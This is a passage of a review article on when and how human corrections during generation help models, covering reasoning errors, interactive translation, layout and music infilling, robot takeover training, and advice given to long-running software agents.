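| Start of the takeover | Minesweeper | Survo | Kakurasu |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 14.8% | 45.9% | 0.6% |
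| After 512 tokens | 19.3% | 50.7% | 3.5% |
| After 1,024 tokens | 17.9% | 49.9% | 3.8% |
| After 2,048 tokens | 12.5% | 51.6% | 3.3% |

On all three puzzles, a short attempt by the small model before the stronger model took over was better than none. This advantage disappeared on Minesweeper when the stronger model also wrote the opening, so the small model seems to have learned more from help that built on its own attempt. In the hypothetical reset model, a correction partway through was also better, but only because an error needs time to appear.

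The drop on Minesweeper after 2,048 tokens may come from the 8,192-token limit on each attempt. Later takeovers left the small model fewer tokens to finish, and more of its attempts reached the limit. These scores also measure what the model learned from the takeovers, which may differ from how much the takeovers helped the attempts in which they occurred.

### The first error

Tyen and colleagues tested the first-error rule by also sending PaLM 2 back to a random step. This corrected only 5 to 22 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 18 to 44 percent when the model went back to the first error, and it made at least as many right answers wrong. Going back to a step after the first error leaves the error in place, and going back to a step before it makes the model redo correct work.

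In the failed solutions that Yang, Bai and colleagues examined, more than 60 percent of first errors came after step 50, so a person who intervened only at the beginning would have found nothing to correct in most of them.

The first error in a run isn't always what makes it fail, since agents often recover unaided. *CausalFlow* (2026) therefore describes a way to search for the decisive step, in which a program replaces one step of a failed run, has the agent redo the rest, and checks whether the run now succeeds. This is useful for studying a failure afterwards, but someone watching a live run has to judge an error before its consequences are known.

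In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how difficult that judgment is. Four language models acted as teachers for a smaller model as it solved mathematics problems, debugged code and answered brain teasers. Some teachers read the student's reasoning a few words at a time and could step in once. Others first saw the whole attempt and learned whether the answer was right.

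| | Teacher follows the reasoning as it unfolds | Teacher knows how the attempt ended |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which the teacher stepped in | 90% | 54% |
| Average point of intervention | 18% of the way through | 56% of the way through |
| Interventions that spoiled a right answer | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| Net gain in right answers per 100 interventions | 20 | 30 |

The informed teachers did less damage partly because they knew which answers to leave alone, so the difference can't all be due to their later timing. The other teachers raised overall accuracy by about 18 points, compared with about 16 for the informed ones, because they stepped in much more often. Indiscriminate early help worked well here because the student got only 43 percent of the answers right on its own. In a smaller test with brain teasers, human teachers who followed the reasoning as it unfolded stepped in less often and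 later than the models did.

### The most uncertain step

The entropy that Cai and colleagues used to choose problems can also pick out steps within a solution, where p is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. In *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated several new continuations from different points in wrong solutions, and counted a point as recoverable if at least one continuation reached the right answer. Of the points where the model was most uncertain, 58 percent were recoverable, compared with at most 12 percent of those where it was most confident. The recoverable share also fell from 63 percent in the first fifth of a solution to 25 percent in the last.

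The comparison of early and late points favors early intervention because an early restart may come before the model has made its mistake, in which case it is just a fresh attempt at the problem.

The researchers built a method that adjusts the model's internal state only at uncertain sentences and only in the earlier part of a solution. Neither restriction clearly improved accuracy. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 74.8 percent with both restrictions, 75.2 percent without the uncertainty rule and 74.0 percent without the position rule. Each restriction cut token use by more than half. *Test-time Prompt Intervention* (2025) also uses entropy to choose which reasoning steps to interrupt, partly for efficiency. A similar saving could matter a great deal in human review, where reviewers' time is the main resource used.

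Uncertainty is not a reliable way to find errors a model makes confidently, such as the unanimous wrong answers on StrategyQA. Human correction may be most valuable for these errors. Wang and colleagues found that a model rarely corrects them by trying again, but a person can supply a step the model would almost never write. The *InT* results support this, since a well-informed replacement step helped on problems where going back and trying again did not.

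### After the structure has settled

The case for waiting comes from video generation. Some video models generate a clip in short chunks, each conditioned on the frames before it, so small faults in color and texture accumulate. To generate each chunk, the model starts from random noise and removes it in a few steps. The early steps, when much of the noise remains, determine the layout of the scene, and the later steps fill in textures and fine detail.

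*Pathwise Test-Time Correction for Autoregressive Long Video Generation* (Xiang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) corrects each chunk automatically during the later steps. The model first predicts the chunk with only the video's first frame as context, which pulls the colors and textures back towards the original. The method then adds noise again and repeats the step with the recent frames back in the context. Without this second pass, the video often flickered.

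In 30-second clips from a model called Self-Forcing, the correction reduced the difference in color between the first and last frames from 1.03 to 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 2. It also slowed generation by a third.

The correction is delayed because the first frame contains a layout as well as colors. If the first frame guides a chunk whose layout is still forming, the new frames may return to the opening scene and lose movement. Xiang and colleagues saw motion decline this way when they kept the first frame in the context at every step.

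The paper's comparison of correction points provides much weaker evidence that a single early correction does harm. The clips had a motion score of 62.5 without correction, 60.2 when corrected only at the earliest of three points, 60.9 when corrected only at the second, and 57.0 when corrected only at the third. The earliest correction also kept the subject as consistent as the later ones did. The main problem therefore seems to be constant pressure towards the first frame.

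This method also has a narrower purpose than most human corrections. It restores the appearance of the first frame the model generated, so it can't fix a mistake in that frame. It acts after the layout of the chunk is largely fixed. A designer could reasonably leave color corrections until the arrangement of a screen is final, but would need to correct a mistake in the arrangement earlier.

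## Studies of people correcting translations, outlines, scenes and music during generation

Interactive machine translation is the oldest practical test of human correction during generation. A program proposes a translation, a translator changes a word, and the program rewrites the rest of the sentence to fit. Research on it dates to at least 1997, and similar systems now exist for object outlines, room plans and music. Many of the experiments use simulated users, so their results should be considered separately from results with real people.

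### Translating one sentence

*An Interactive Machine Translation Framework for Modernizing Historical Documents* (2019) describes the standard procedure, which starts with a complete machine translation. The user reads from the left and replaces the first wrong word. This confirms the words before it, so the model keeps everything up to and including the correction and generates a new ending. The cycle repeats until the user accepts the sentence.

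Knowles and Koehn (2016), in *Neural Interactive Translation Prediction*, point out that a neural translation model needs almost no modification to predict the next word from the translator's words instead of its own, much as it predicted from the true words in training. Their example is a German news sentence about a company that plans to hire. The table shows every word where the model's suggestion differed from a human translation, and one where it agreed.

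| Approved text ends with | Model suggests | Human translation has |
|---|---|---|
| will start | job | interviewing |
| start interviewing | talks | applicants |
| interviewing applicants | this | this |
| this month, | and | with |
| with staff | numbers | levels |
| staff levels | increasing | rising |
| from October | to | through |

The word stroke ratio is the number of words the user types divided by the number of words in the final translation. Here it is 6 out of 18, or 33 percent. *Segment-Based Interactive Machine Translation for Pre-trained Models* (2024) defines the keystroke ratio as the same calculation with characters. If the user types the six words in full and we count only letters, it is 45 out of 103, or 44 percent. It would be lower if the model completed "levels" as soon as the user typed the "l". Neither ratio includes the time the user spends reading the suggestions.

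Knowles and Koehn simulated the translator in this example by feeding the model an existing human translation one word at a time. They counted every prediction that differed from that translation as a mistake, though a real translator might have accepted "numbers" or "increasing". About a fifth of the model's wrong predictions were synonyms of the expected word.

### Recovery after a corrected word

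Knowles and Koehn ran this simulation on 2,999 news sentences to compare the neural model with an older phrase-based system, which assembles translations from stored phrases. The two scored equally on a standard automatic measure of translation quality, but the neural model was much better at resuming after a correction.

The neural model predicted 61.6 percent of words correctly overall. Its accuracy fell to 55.9 percent on the word right after its first mistake in a sentence, then recovered to 61.8 percent on the next word. The phrase-based system predicted 43.3 percent of words correctly overall, but only 28.6 percent right after its first mistake. It also produced 7,129 wrong words in runs of more than 15 consecutive errors, compared with 93 for the neural model.

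Recovery depended on how far off the model had been. It predicted the following word correctly 44.1 percent of the time when it had given the right word a probability below 1 percent, and 72.1 percent of the time when that probability had been between 25 and 50 percent.

The simulated translator replaced each wrong word before the model continued, so a wrong word left in the context can't explain the dip after a mistake. The dip may reflect difficult passages, where several words in a row are hard to predict. Knowles and Koehn also suggest that a series of words the model finds improbable can disrupt its attention to the source sentence. They did not test the model continuing from its own wrong words, so the experiment measures how well the model recovers with correction, but not how much the correction contributed.

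### Professional translators

Green, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*, tested the procedure on 32 professional translators, half working from French to English and half from English to German. Each translated some sentences interactively and others by post-editing, which means editing a finished machine draft without further suggestions. A person corrected the output in both conditions, so the experiment compares correction during generation with correction afterwards.

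The interactive mode was slower than post-editing. It took an estimated 55 seconds per sentence instead of 46 for French to English, and 63 instead of 52 for English to German. Professional raters slightly preferred the interactive translations from French. After adjustment for differences between translators and sentences, an interactive translation had an estimated 53 percent chance of being preferred to a post-edited one. The raters showed no clear preference for English to German.

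All the translators had experience with post-editing, but the interactive mode was new to them, and many thought they could become as fast with it after practice. The experiment also used a phrase-based system, the type that recovered poorly in Knowles and Koehn's simulation. A neural model might have narrowed the gap, but translators would still have to read each new ending, which takes time even when the ending saves typing.

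The corrections were also somewhat useful as training data. Retuning the English-to-German system on interactive corrections reduced the editing its output needed by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for retuning on post-edits. Nearly all of the larger gain came from extra features that Green and colleagues could extract only from the interactive logs.

### Rewriting the whole ending or only the faulty part

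Regenerating everything after a correction removes any later text that depended on the error, but it also discards later words that were right. With infilling, the user instead marks the faulty parts and the model fills only those gaps. In *Correct-and-Memorize*, Weng, Zhou and colleagues (2019) let users correct words in any order, so users could fix the most serious error first. The paper reports that this took fewer corrections than earlier methods. *TranSmart* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a public translation tool that also lets people work out of order.

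Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IMTLab*, compared the two approaches on the same model, which they had trained to fill gaps. A simulated user corrected each translation until it exactly matched the reference. The researchers counted one keystroke for each character typed and for each deletion, replacement or gap marked. The table shows the average number of keystrokes per sentence.

| Direction | Edit the first draft only | Regenerate the whole ending | Fill only the gaps |
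|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 85.6 | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| German to English | 73.5 | 60.5 | 62.5 |
| Chinese to English | 105.2 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| English to Chinese | 36.6 | 31.5 | 42.4 |

Regenerating the ending always took the fewest keystrokes, although it discarded words that were already right. For English to Chinese, filling gaps took more keystrokes than editing the first draft with no further help. This is probably partly because marking the gaps takes extra keystrokes, which matter more when the sentence has few characters to type.

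The researchers then had three human translators work on 100 sentences per direction, using whichever operations they liked. The translators averaged 40.3 keystrokes with a model that could only regenerate the ending and 40.7 with the gap-filling model, which needed slightly fewer rounds. They learned which operations worked best for a given output, which the simulated user could not do. However, the researchers told them to reproduce the reference translation, so, like the simulated user, they were working from an answer the model didn't have.

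Knowles and Koehn tried a compromise between the two approaches to save computing time. After a correction, the model predicted only three new words, and a program joined them to the end of the old draft. For example, one draft began "A sovereign prelate of the Champions League". When the simulated translator replaced "sovereign" with "confident", the model predicted "start to the" and the program kept "Champions League season" from the old draft. This took about 54 milliseconds, compared with about 140 milliseconds to regenerate a 20-word sentence. Accuracy fell from 61.6 to 56.4 percent, and the method worked less well when a correction changed the word order.

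### The same number of edits, at once or in rounds

Spreading a fixed number of corrections over several rounds can help. In *Interactive Text Generation*, Faltings, Galley and colleagues (2023) trained models to reconstruct sentences from news summaries with help from a simulated user who knew the target. The user inserted, deleted or replaced six words in total, either all at the start or two in each of three rounds, and the model rewrote the draft after each round.

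With three rounds, scores on three automatic measures of similarity to the target were about 4 to 7 percentage points higher. Human judges who had not steered either output then compared 1,000 pairs. They found the three-round version closer to the target in meaning in 54 percent of judgments and the one-round version closer in 37 percent. They slightly preferred the one-round version for fluency.

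The later edits could respond to what the model had already generated. A model given "NASA" may add "spacecraft" without help, so the user can supply a less predictable word instead. Six edits spread over three rounds can therefore provide more information than six made at the start. The experiment controls for the number of edits but not for how much information they provide.

In one of the paper's examples, a wrong guess also persisted through three successive drafts. The target sentence was about the Large Hadron Collider, but the simulated user first supplied only "LHC". The model wrote about a telescope until the user replaced it with the collider's name. The correction seems to have stopped the error, but it also supplied a name the model was unlikely to find on its own.

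Faltings and colleagues also compared a model that edited individual words with one that rewrote the sentence from left to right. The editing model scored higher, whereas regenerating the ending did better in *IMTLab*. These results don't conflict, because *IMTLab* measured the effort needed to reach an exact target, while Faltings and colleagues measured how close the model came with a fixed number of edits. The two models Faltings and colleagues compared also had different designs, so local editing may not be the only reason the editing model scored higher.

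### Translation with language models

*IMTLab* tested a March 2023 version of ChatGPT. On the sentences given to the human translators, editing ChatGPT's first draft without further help from the model would have taken 66.9 keystrokes per sentence, compared with 39.3 when ChatGPT filled gaps interactively. For the specialized gap-filling model, the number fell from 72 to 40.7. ChatGPT's better first drafts therefore gave it only a small advantage once people could interact with the model.

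The main difficulty was that ChatGPT did not always keep the words the user had approved, because it received them as an instruction, whereas the older models had to continue from the translator's prefix. ChatGPT completed at most 81 percent of sentences before simulated users gave up, but this rose to 94 percent with real translators, who could choose their operations.

Many recent systems no longer force the model to keep a corrected word. In *Feedback as an Interface*, the model receives its earlier translation with a score out of 100 and a written explanation. It may revise any part of the sentence or leave it unchanged. This method is easier for someone who can describe a problem but can't write the correct translation, but the model can change words that were already right.

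Other systems have the model look for errors and leave the repair to the person. *TranslationCorrect* (Wasti, Hung and colleagues, 2025) combines machine translation with automatic error marking by either a specialized program or a language model. In a user study, the tool made people more efficient and more satisfied than conventional annotation methods did. Participants edited finished drafts, so the study doesn't test whether a model continues better after a correction. *CHORUS* (2026), which develops a system of several AI agents for professional translators, notes that language models can produce useful edits but still need human checking.

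### Outlines and rooms

*Annotating Object Instances with a Polygon-RNN* (Castrejón, Kundu and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that traces an object in a photograph by predicting the corners of its outline one at a time, each based on the ones before it. If an annotator moves a misplaced corner, the model uses the new position to predict the remaining corners, much as a translation model can use a corrected word to predict the rest of a sentence. To measure how many clicks this saved, the researchers simulated an annotator who moved any corner that was too far from the reference outline.

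*Human-in-the-Loop Local Corrections of 3D Scene Layouts via Infilling* (Xie, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to regenerate individual parts of a room layout. The model, based on the earlier SceneScript system, turns a 3D scan into a sequence of commands that each place a wall, door or window. A person wearing a mixed-reality headset sees the predicted layout over the real room and clicks on a faulty element. In less than a second, the model generates a replacement from the scan and the rest of the layout.

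The researchers compared a person with an automatic rule for choosing what to correct on recordings of 25 real environments. The same model made the repairs in both cases. The rule chose at random among disagreements between the layout and the walls, doors and windows that an image-recognition model detected in the video. The layouts improved faster and came closer to the hand-annotated reference when a person chose, which suggests that people can help by finding errors even if the model does all the repairs. Because the rule chose at random, a better one might close some of the gap.

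In live demonstrations, three scenes needed 17, 22 and 54 interactions. The person could also rescan poorly covered areas while working, so some of the improvement might have come from better data. To check this, the researchers ran the model again on the complete final scan without local corrections. It still placed too few or too many doors and windows, or put them in the wrong places, so a better scan was not enough to replace the person's corrections in these three scenes.

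In a separate study, the researchers selected the faulty elements and ten participants only chose between the repairs. Participants preferred those from the specially trained model in 57 percent of comparisons and those from the original SceneScript in 19 percent, and liked neither in the rest.

Local repair is easier when little is missing. In a synthetic test, the model scored 99.4 out of 100 when it had to replace one wall and 84.3 when it had to replace four or more. When only one wall is missing, the model can largely copy its corners from the neighboring walls. If the person has overlooked errors in those walls, the model may therefore build the new wall from wrong corners. Regenerating a larger area would remove those errors but might lose parts that were right.

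### Music

Music has a similar trade-off. In *Music Proofreading with RefinPaint*, Ramoneda, Rocamora and Akama (2024) measured how well a model predicted missing parts of a selected piano passage. Its average prediction loss, where lower is better, rose from 0.56 when 5 percent of the passage was missing to 0.86 when all of it was missing.

Their system uses this by regenerating only the weakest notes in each round. A second model, trained to distinguish original notes from generated ones, marks the notes to replace, and the user can change its choices. Without human intervention, ten rounds produced passages that 15 listeners generally preferred to the first attempt. Unlike the layout model, which mostly copied itself, this system improved through automatic revision, with a separately trained model choosing what to change.

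The researchers also had four amateur composers use the tool on their own pieces. All four said it improved their draft and could save time compared with manual proofreading. Two particularly valued being able to change which notes the system would replace. The researchers did not compare the tool with manual editing or fully automatic revision, so these answers show only that the composers found it useful.

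*Compose with Me* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which the user marks the bars of music they dislike and the model replaces only those. After each round, the system also adjusts the model to make similar bars less likely. With simulated users, this adjustment reduced the number of rounds needed by about 44 percent.

But this simulated user rejected a randomly chosen part of each piece, and its satisfaction increased as the model's internal representation of that part became more like that of another random part. Neither step reflected musical taste, so the 44 percent saving may not carry over to people. In a separate test, 41 listeners rated finished music without marking any bars. The adjustment raised the average creativity rating from 3.34 to 3.59 out of 5 but hardly changed the ratings for musicality, naturalness or fit.

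### Saved effort and prevented errors

In translation, a correction often improves the text after it. Regenerating the ending after each correction took fewer keystrokes than editing the first draft, which would not have happened if each correction had fixed only one word. The simulated user in *IMTLab* saved 14 to 22 percent of keystrokes this way with the gap-filling model. Real translators may save more typing, but the study by Green and colleagues suggests that fewer keystrokes do not necessarily mean less work.

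The savings don't show that errors would have grown without the correction. When a translator replaces "numbers" with "levels", the original word is not an error, and the new one mainly indicates which wording the translator prefers. Even if the first word is wrong, its replacement also gives the model information about the target, as the designers' versions did in the layout experiment.

The first draft shows what the model wrote without help, but not which of its later errors resulted from earlier ones. A direct test would have the model continue the same sentence from a wrong word, from an acceptable synonym and from the reference word. Bilingual judges could then count the errors in each ending without penalizing differences in style.

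Local regeneration is even less suited to measuring the growth of errors, because it leaves the rest of the work unchanged. Replacing one wall can make a room plan more accurate, but it can't prevent an error in a wall the model has already placed. It can affect only later repairs that use the new wall as context. The room and music studies did not measure whether earlier repairs reduced errors in later ones.

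## People stepping in on robots and software agents

A translator can replace a wrong word in a translation program's output, but a robot that drops a cup can't undo the drop and has to continue from there. People who supervise robots therefore often take control as soon as something starts to go wrong. Researchers have mostly used these takeovers as training data and then tested the robots without help. Their studies provide good evidence that corrections can improve later runs, but much less evidence about whether they improve the run in which the person stepped in.

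### The takeover loop

Labeling every situation, as DAgger requires, is awkward for a human expert. A driver who has to supply the right steering angle while a program steers gets little feedback from the car, so the labels are likely to get worse. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let the person take full control instead. Their human-gated version of DAgger works in four steps:

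1. The program drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation.
2. The person takes the wheel, steers back to safety and returns control to the program.
3. The researchers add the person's actions during the takeover to the training data, along with the sensor readings at those moments.
4. They retrain the program and start again.

Kelly and colleagues also tried this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. In a test of roughly a kilometer, a program trained only on recorded driving left the road six times and hit one simulated car. A program trained with ordinary DAgger left the road once and hit one simulated car, and the one trained on takeovers did neither. They caution that this is too little driving for a firm conclusion.

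The program consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers recorded how much the networks disagreed whenever the person took over. They used the average disagreement at the later takeovers as a warning threshold. In simulation, the collision rate was about 12 times higher when the program started in a situation above this threshold than below it. People had stepped in where the program was likely to fail, which is useful for training but makes records of interventions hard to interpret.

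### Adding trial and error

A robot that only copies a person's recoveries cannot become better than that person. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combined takeovers with reinforcement learning, in which the robot also learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. The system, HIL-SERL, learned tasks such as pushing a memory card into a motherboard and threading a belt over pulleys. Training took one to six hours per task, and the robot then succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each task.

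On ten of these tasks, the researchers also trained a robot with HG-DAgger, using the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions. That robot succeeded in 54 percent of attempts on average. The benefit of a given amount of correction therefore depends heavily on how the robot learns from it.

In another comparison, Luo and colleagues removed the corrections but gave the robot 200 recorded demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. It succeeded 48 percent of the time on the memory card task and never on fitting a car dashboard, compared with 100 percent on both with corrections. On a third task, flipping an object in a pan, it reached 100 percent without corrections. The researchers describe interventions on that task as difficult and undesirable, which makes sense for such a quick movement.

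They also warn against long takeovers in which the person completes the task. The learning method may then overvalue the situations that came before the takeover, as if the robot could have succeeded from there by itself. In their experience, the robot learned faster when the person made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

### Going back before going on

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changed what the person does after taking over. The person first moves the robot back to a position like those in its earlier demonstrations, then completes the current part of the task. For example, a person helping a robot hang up a shirt might pull the hanger out of the collar before inserting it again.

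The researchers argue that returning to a familiar position is easier to learn than finishing the task from an awkward one. Returning also lets the robot try again. If each try had an independent 50 percent chance of success, the robot would have an 87.5 percent chance of succeeding within three tries.

After training on five hours of data, the robot hung up the shirt in 78.3 percent of 60 attempts. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, had reached 75 percent with about 89 hours of demonstrations, though on a different robot. The new method also did better than HG-DAgger with the same amount of data. In a simulated assembly task, people making ordinary takeovers spent three to ten times as long pushing the task forward as going back, compared with at most about twice as long under the new rule.

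The researchers stopped each episode as soon as the takeover ended. Otherwise the robot would continue from a situation it might never have reached alone, and it would learn less about the situations it does reach. In simulation, stopping there gave better results for the same amount of data. But because the recordings end with the takeover, they can't show whether it would have improved the rest of the run.

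### Large robot models

The company Physical Intelligence applied takeovers to a much larger model. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles cardboard boxes. For the boxes, the researchers ran two rounds of data collection, each with 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which a person could step in. Afterwards, the robot completed about twice as many boxes per hour. It folded and labeled a box within the ten-minute limit in about 90 percent of attempts.

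The same method also worked without corrections. The robot practiced folding T-shirts and shorts for two rounds of 300 attempts, with only a success or failure label for each. Its success rate rose above 90 percent, and it folded 50 percent more items per hour. In a stricter test that required the collar to face up, it reached 97 percent, again without corrections. Nobody trained it on the boxes without corrections, so it is unknown how much the corrections contributed there.

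Amin and colleagues think human takeovers are good for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot things it wouldn't try by itself, but not for improving subtler qualities such as speed. Stepping in also disrupts the run, and even experts do it inconsistently. Their training method nevertheless marks every human correction as a good action.

A newer system, *SmoothRL* (Gao, Nong and colleagues, 2026), leaves an existing robot model unchanged and trains a small network to make slight corrections to its movements. After 250 practice episodes, success rose from 39 to 94 percent at tossing an object into a bin, from 8 to 83 percent at capping a pen and from 30 to 90 percent at cutting open a taped box. These rates come from only 18, 12 and 10 test attempts, respectively. On the box task, success fell to 20 percent after 150 episodes before it recovered.

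The operator stepped in as needed to keep a balance between successful and failed episodes. The researchers compared the robot's performance before and after practice, but they did not compare practice with and without corrections, so trial and error alone might account for much of the gain.

| Study and task | Human corrections in training | Success of the trained robot alone | Success when trained without corrections |
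|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, memory card | Frequent at first, then fewer | 100% | 48% |
| Luo and colleagues, car dashboard | Frequent at first, then fewer | 100% | 0% |
| Hu and colleagues, shirt on hanger | Part of five hours of data | 78% | Lower, with more demonstrations instead |
| Amin and colleagues, folding and labeling boxes | 720 attempts with a person ready to step in | About 90% | Not tested |
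| Gao and colleagues, tossing | As needed, number not reported | 94% | Not tested |

*ReF-HIL* (2026) is a method for learning from a person's corrections on five real tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects. The paper reports autonomous success separately from the amount of human intervention, which matters because a robot can look competent while a person is doing much of the work.

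### How close these robots are to autoregressive models

Most of these robots are only analogous to a model that writes text. The programs studied by Kelly and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues choose each action from the current sensor readings, without using their own earlier actions as input. The robot in *RaC* generates a full second of movement at once, carries out the first half, then takes in new sensor readings. Earlier mistakes still affect later actions because they change the surroundings that the robot senses. For example, a badly gripped shirt appears in the next camera image.

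The Physical Intelligence model is partly autoregressive. It writes its next sub-task, such as "pick up the coffee cup", one token at a time and then generates the movements for that sub-task together. *SmoothRL* comes closest to generating movements autoregressively. Five times a second, its model plans a new stretch of movement that has to continue from the six actions already under way. If a person has just stepped in, those six actions are the person's, so the model continues directly from the correction.

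This difference affects how far the results carry over to text. If a robot acts only on what it currently sees, a person can remove all trace of an error by putting the robot's arm and the shirt back where they were before it. This is the perfect reset in the hypothetical 100-step run. A language model may still have the failed attempt in its context, which can make it more likely to repeat the mistake.

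*SmoothRL* also provides some rare evidence about human help during a run. The operator could either replace the robot's movement completely or add a small adjustment to it. For the most distant bins, about 30 percent of throws succeeded with a full takeover and about 80 percent with an adjustment. A full takeover requires the operator to match the speed of a swinging arm, whereas an adjustment keeps the robot's timing and changes only the aim. Gao and colleagues don't give the robot's unaided success rate for those bins, so it's unclear how much either kind of help added.

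### Advising a software agent for 30 hours

Software agents built on language models are fully autoregressive, and their tasks can last for days, too long for anyone to watch every step. *Interaction As Intelligence Part2* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces APOLLO, a method in which people check on an agent occasionally and give advice when it drifts off course.

The researchers wrote 18 training tasks in AI research, such as finding data for a translation model or designing a filter for mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted them while two annotators watched its actions, files and terminal output on a screen. The annotators decided how often to check, which might be every ten minutes while the agent wrote a training script and every six hours while the script ran. A run could last more than 30 hours, including time when the annotators were asleep.

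An annotator could write a message at any time. The system held it until the agent finished its current action, then added it to the agent's context along with the result of that action. The researchers encouraged general advice over ready-made solutions. For instance, an annotator might tell the agent to look up the right data format in a software package's instructions, instead of writing the configuration file for the agent.

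Even an advised run contains many bad steps, so the researchers masked the unreliable ones before training. Simple rules caught actions that had produced an error message, and a language model looked for others, such as actions that contradicted the annotator's advice or ignored a script the agent should have used. The new model still reads the masked actions during training but doesn't learn to produce them, so it can learn how to continue after a mistake without learning to make it.

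The researchers trained GLM-4.5, an open-weight language model, on the remaining actions. They tested it on InnovatorBench, a set of 20 other AI research tasks scored from 0 to 100. They also trained one version on runs without human advice and another on advised runs without masking.

| Version of GLM-4.5 | Average final score | Average best score during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.85 | 13.35 |
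| Trained without human advice | 12.66 | 12.97 |
| Trained with advice but no masking | 18.46 | 18.61 |
| Trained with advice and masking | 21.86 | 24.01 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of more than 50 percent over the untrained model and 28 percent over the version trained without human advice. The second figure doesn't match the results. By final score, the full method did 84 percent better than the untrained model and 73 percent better than the version without advice. The 28 percent is close to the 29 percent effect of masking on the best score, so the abstract may give the figure for the wrong comparison.

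### What the comparison isolates

Whichever figure is right, it measures how useful the advised runs were as training material. Claude Sonnet 4 received all the advice, and GLM-4.5 worked on the test tasks without an annotator, so the result doesn't show how much the advice improved the advised runs themselves. Fu and colleagues could have measured that by comparing Claude's scores on the 18 training tasks with and without advice.

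The comparison between the two trained versions of GLM-4.5 is fairly well controlled, since both learned from Claude's attempts at research tasks and the researchers masked bad actions in both. The version trained without the annotators' advice barely improved on the untrained model overall. It got much worse at tasks that involved creating extra training data, where its score fell from 25.49 to 6.87. In one task, it chose slow software and needed 31 hours to finish. The annotators' advice seems to have kept GLM-4.5 from learning some of Claude's bad habits.

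But the advice also contained knowledge that Claude didn't have or didn't use, such as which tools were fast and how researchers usually approach such problems. If the original instructions had included this knowledge, Claude might have produced equally good runs without anyone watching. Another model might also have given similar advice. Without testing both alternatives, we can't tell whether the gain came from the annotators' knowledge, the timing of their advice or having a person in that role.

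The masking also complicates the comparison, because the researchers wrote some of their own preferences into the filter, such as an instruction to reject certain slow ways of running a model. The version trained "without human interaction" therefore still received some human guidance, which might make the advice look less effective than it was.

The test is also small, and one task accounts for about a quarter of the average improvement over the untrained model. The best score on that task rose from 22.90 to 75.69. The task used a software framework absent from the training tasks, so the improvement is unlikely to come from memorized instructions.

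The trained model also worked productively for longer. It scored about the same as the untrained model during the first four hours, but it kept improving until hour 16, while the untrained model leveled off. In one task, the untrained model checked on a job every 30 or 60 seconds and stopped the job before it had finished loading, while the trained model waited. This suggests that people's corrections can teach an agent to avoid mistakes that end long runs early, although it doesn't show that each earlier mistake had been causing later ones.

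### Help during the run

Several systems let people help a software agent while it works. *CowPilot* (2025) describes a browser extension in which an agent either carries out a web task from start to finish or works on it with a person. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents a research tool from Microsoft that lets people plan a task with the agent, share the work and use safeguards on its actions.

Having two modes makes it easy to run the same task with and without a person. But a higher success rate in the shared mode wouldn't necessarily mean the agent made fewer mistakes on the steps it did itself. Suppose a task has 17 easy steps, which the agent gets right 99 percent of the time, and three hard ones, which it gets right 70 percent of the time. It would complete the task about 29 percent of the time. If a person did the three hard steps perfectly, success would rise to about 84 percent, even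 though the agent was no more accurate on the easy steps. The success rate alone therefore can't show whether a correction prevents later errors.

Microsoft's researchers tested their tool in several ways, including simulations of users and qualitative studies with real users. A qualitative study can show whether people notice problems and find the controls useful, but neither method measures how much real people's corrections reduce later errors.

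### Why records of interruptions mislead

Companies that offer coding agents can record how often and when people interrupt the agents, and whether the work succeeds afterwards. These records cover far more runs than any experiment, and they show how people behave when they have a real stake in the result. But they can't show the effect of an interruption, because people mostly interrupt runs that are already going badly.

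An invented example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose people run a coding agent 1,000 times. Interrupting a run that is on track has no effect, but interrupting one that has gone off track raises its chance of success from 20 to 50 percent.

| State of the run | Number of runs | Share interrupted | Success if left alone | Success if interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 800 | 10% | 90% | 90% |
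| In trouble | 200 | 70% | 20% | 50% |

Interruptions raised the success rate by 19 percentage points on average in the runs where people used them. Yet the records would show that 65 percent of interrupted runs succeeded, compared with 85 percent of the others, so interruptions would appear to lower the rate by 20 points.

The HIL-SERL results are a real example of this pattern. During training, people intervened often while the robot was failing and stopped as it approached 100 percent success. A record of those episodes would therefore link more intervention with less success. Yet when trained without any corrections, the robot never learned to fit the dashboard.

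Records can also make interruptions look more helpful than they are. A comparison of an agent's work just before and just after an interruption starts from a moment when something had gone wrong. Many runs would have improved from there anyway, as the unaided recoveries that Duan and colleagues counted show. A success rate that includes assisted runs similarly overstates how well the agent works alone. Luo and colleagues point out that their HG-DAgger robot probably performed worse than its training curve suggested, because people had rescued many of the episodes counted as successes.

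Comparing interrupted and uninterrupted runs of the same task controls for differences between tasks. But two runs of the same task can still go very differently, and people step in because of something they see on the screen, such as a strange plan or a test that keeps failing. Analysts would have to measure everything that prompted the person to act. An experienced programmer may also step in earlier and give better advice than a beginner, so a link between early interruptions and success could reflect the programmer's skill rather than the timing. Some users will abandon a hopeless run, which removes the worst cases from the interrupted group.

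Researchers can copy a software agent's run, which lets them compare runs that start from the same flawed output. When a person decides to step in, researchers could save the agent's context and files, then continue one copy with the correction and one without it. The average difference between the copies over many runs would show the effect of the corrections. The environment that Fu and colleagues used can already save and restore its state. The method works only for tasks that stay inside such an environment, because researchers can't test both continuations on, for example, a customer who has already received a wrong email.

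## What happens when the human signal is noisy or wrong

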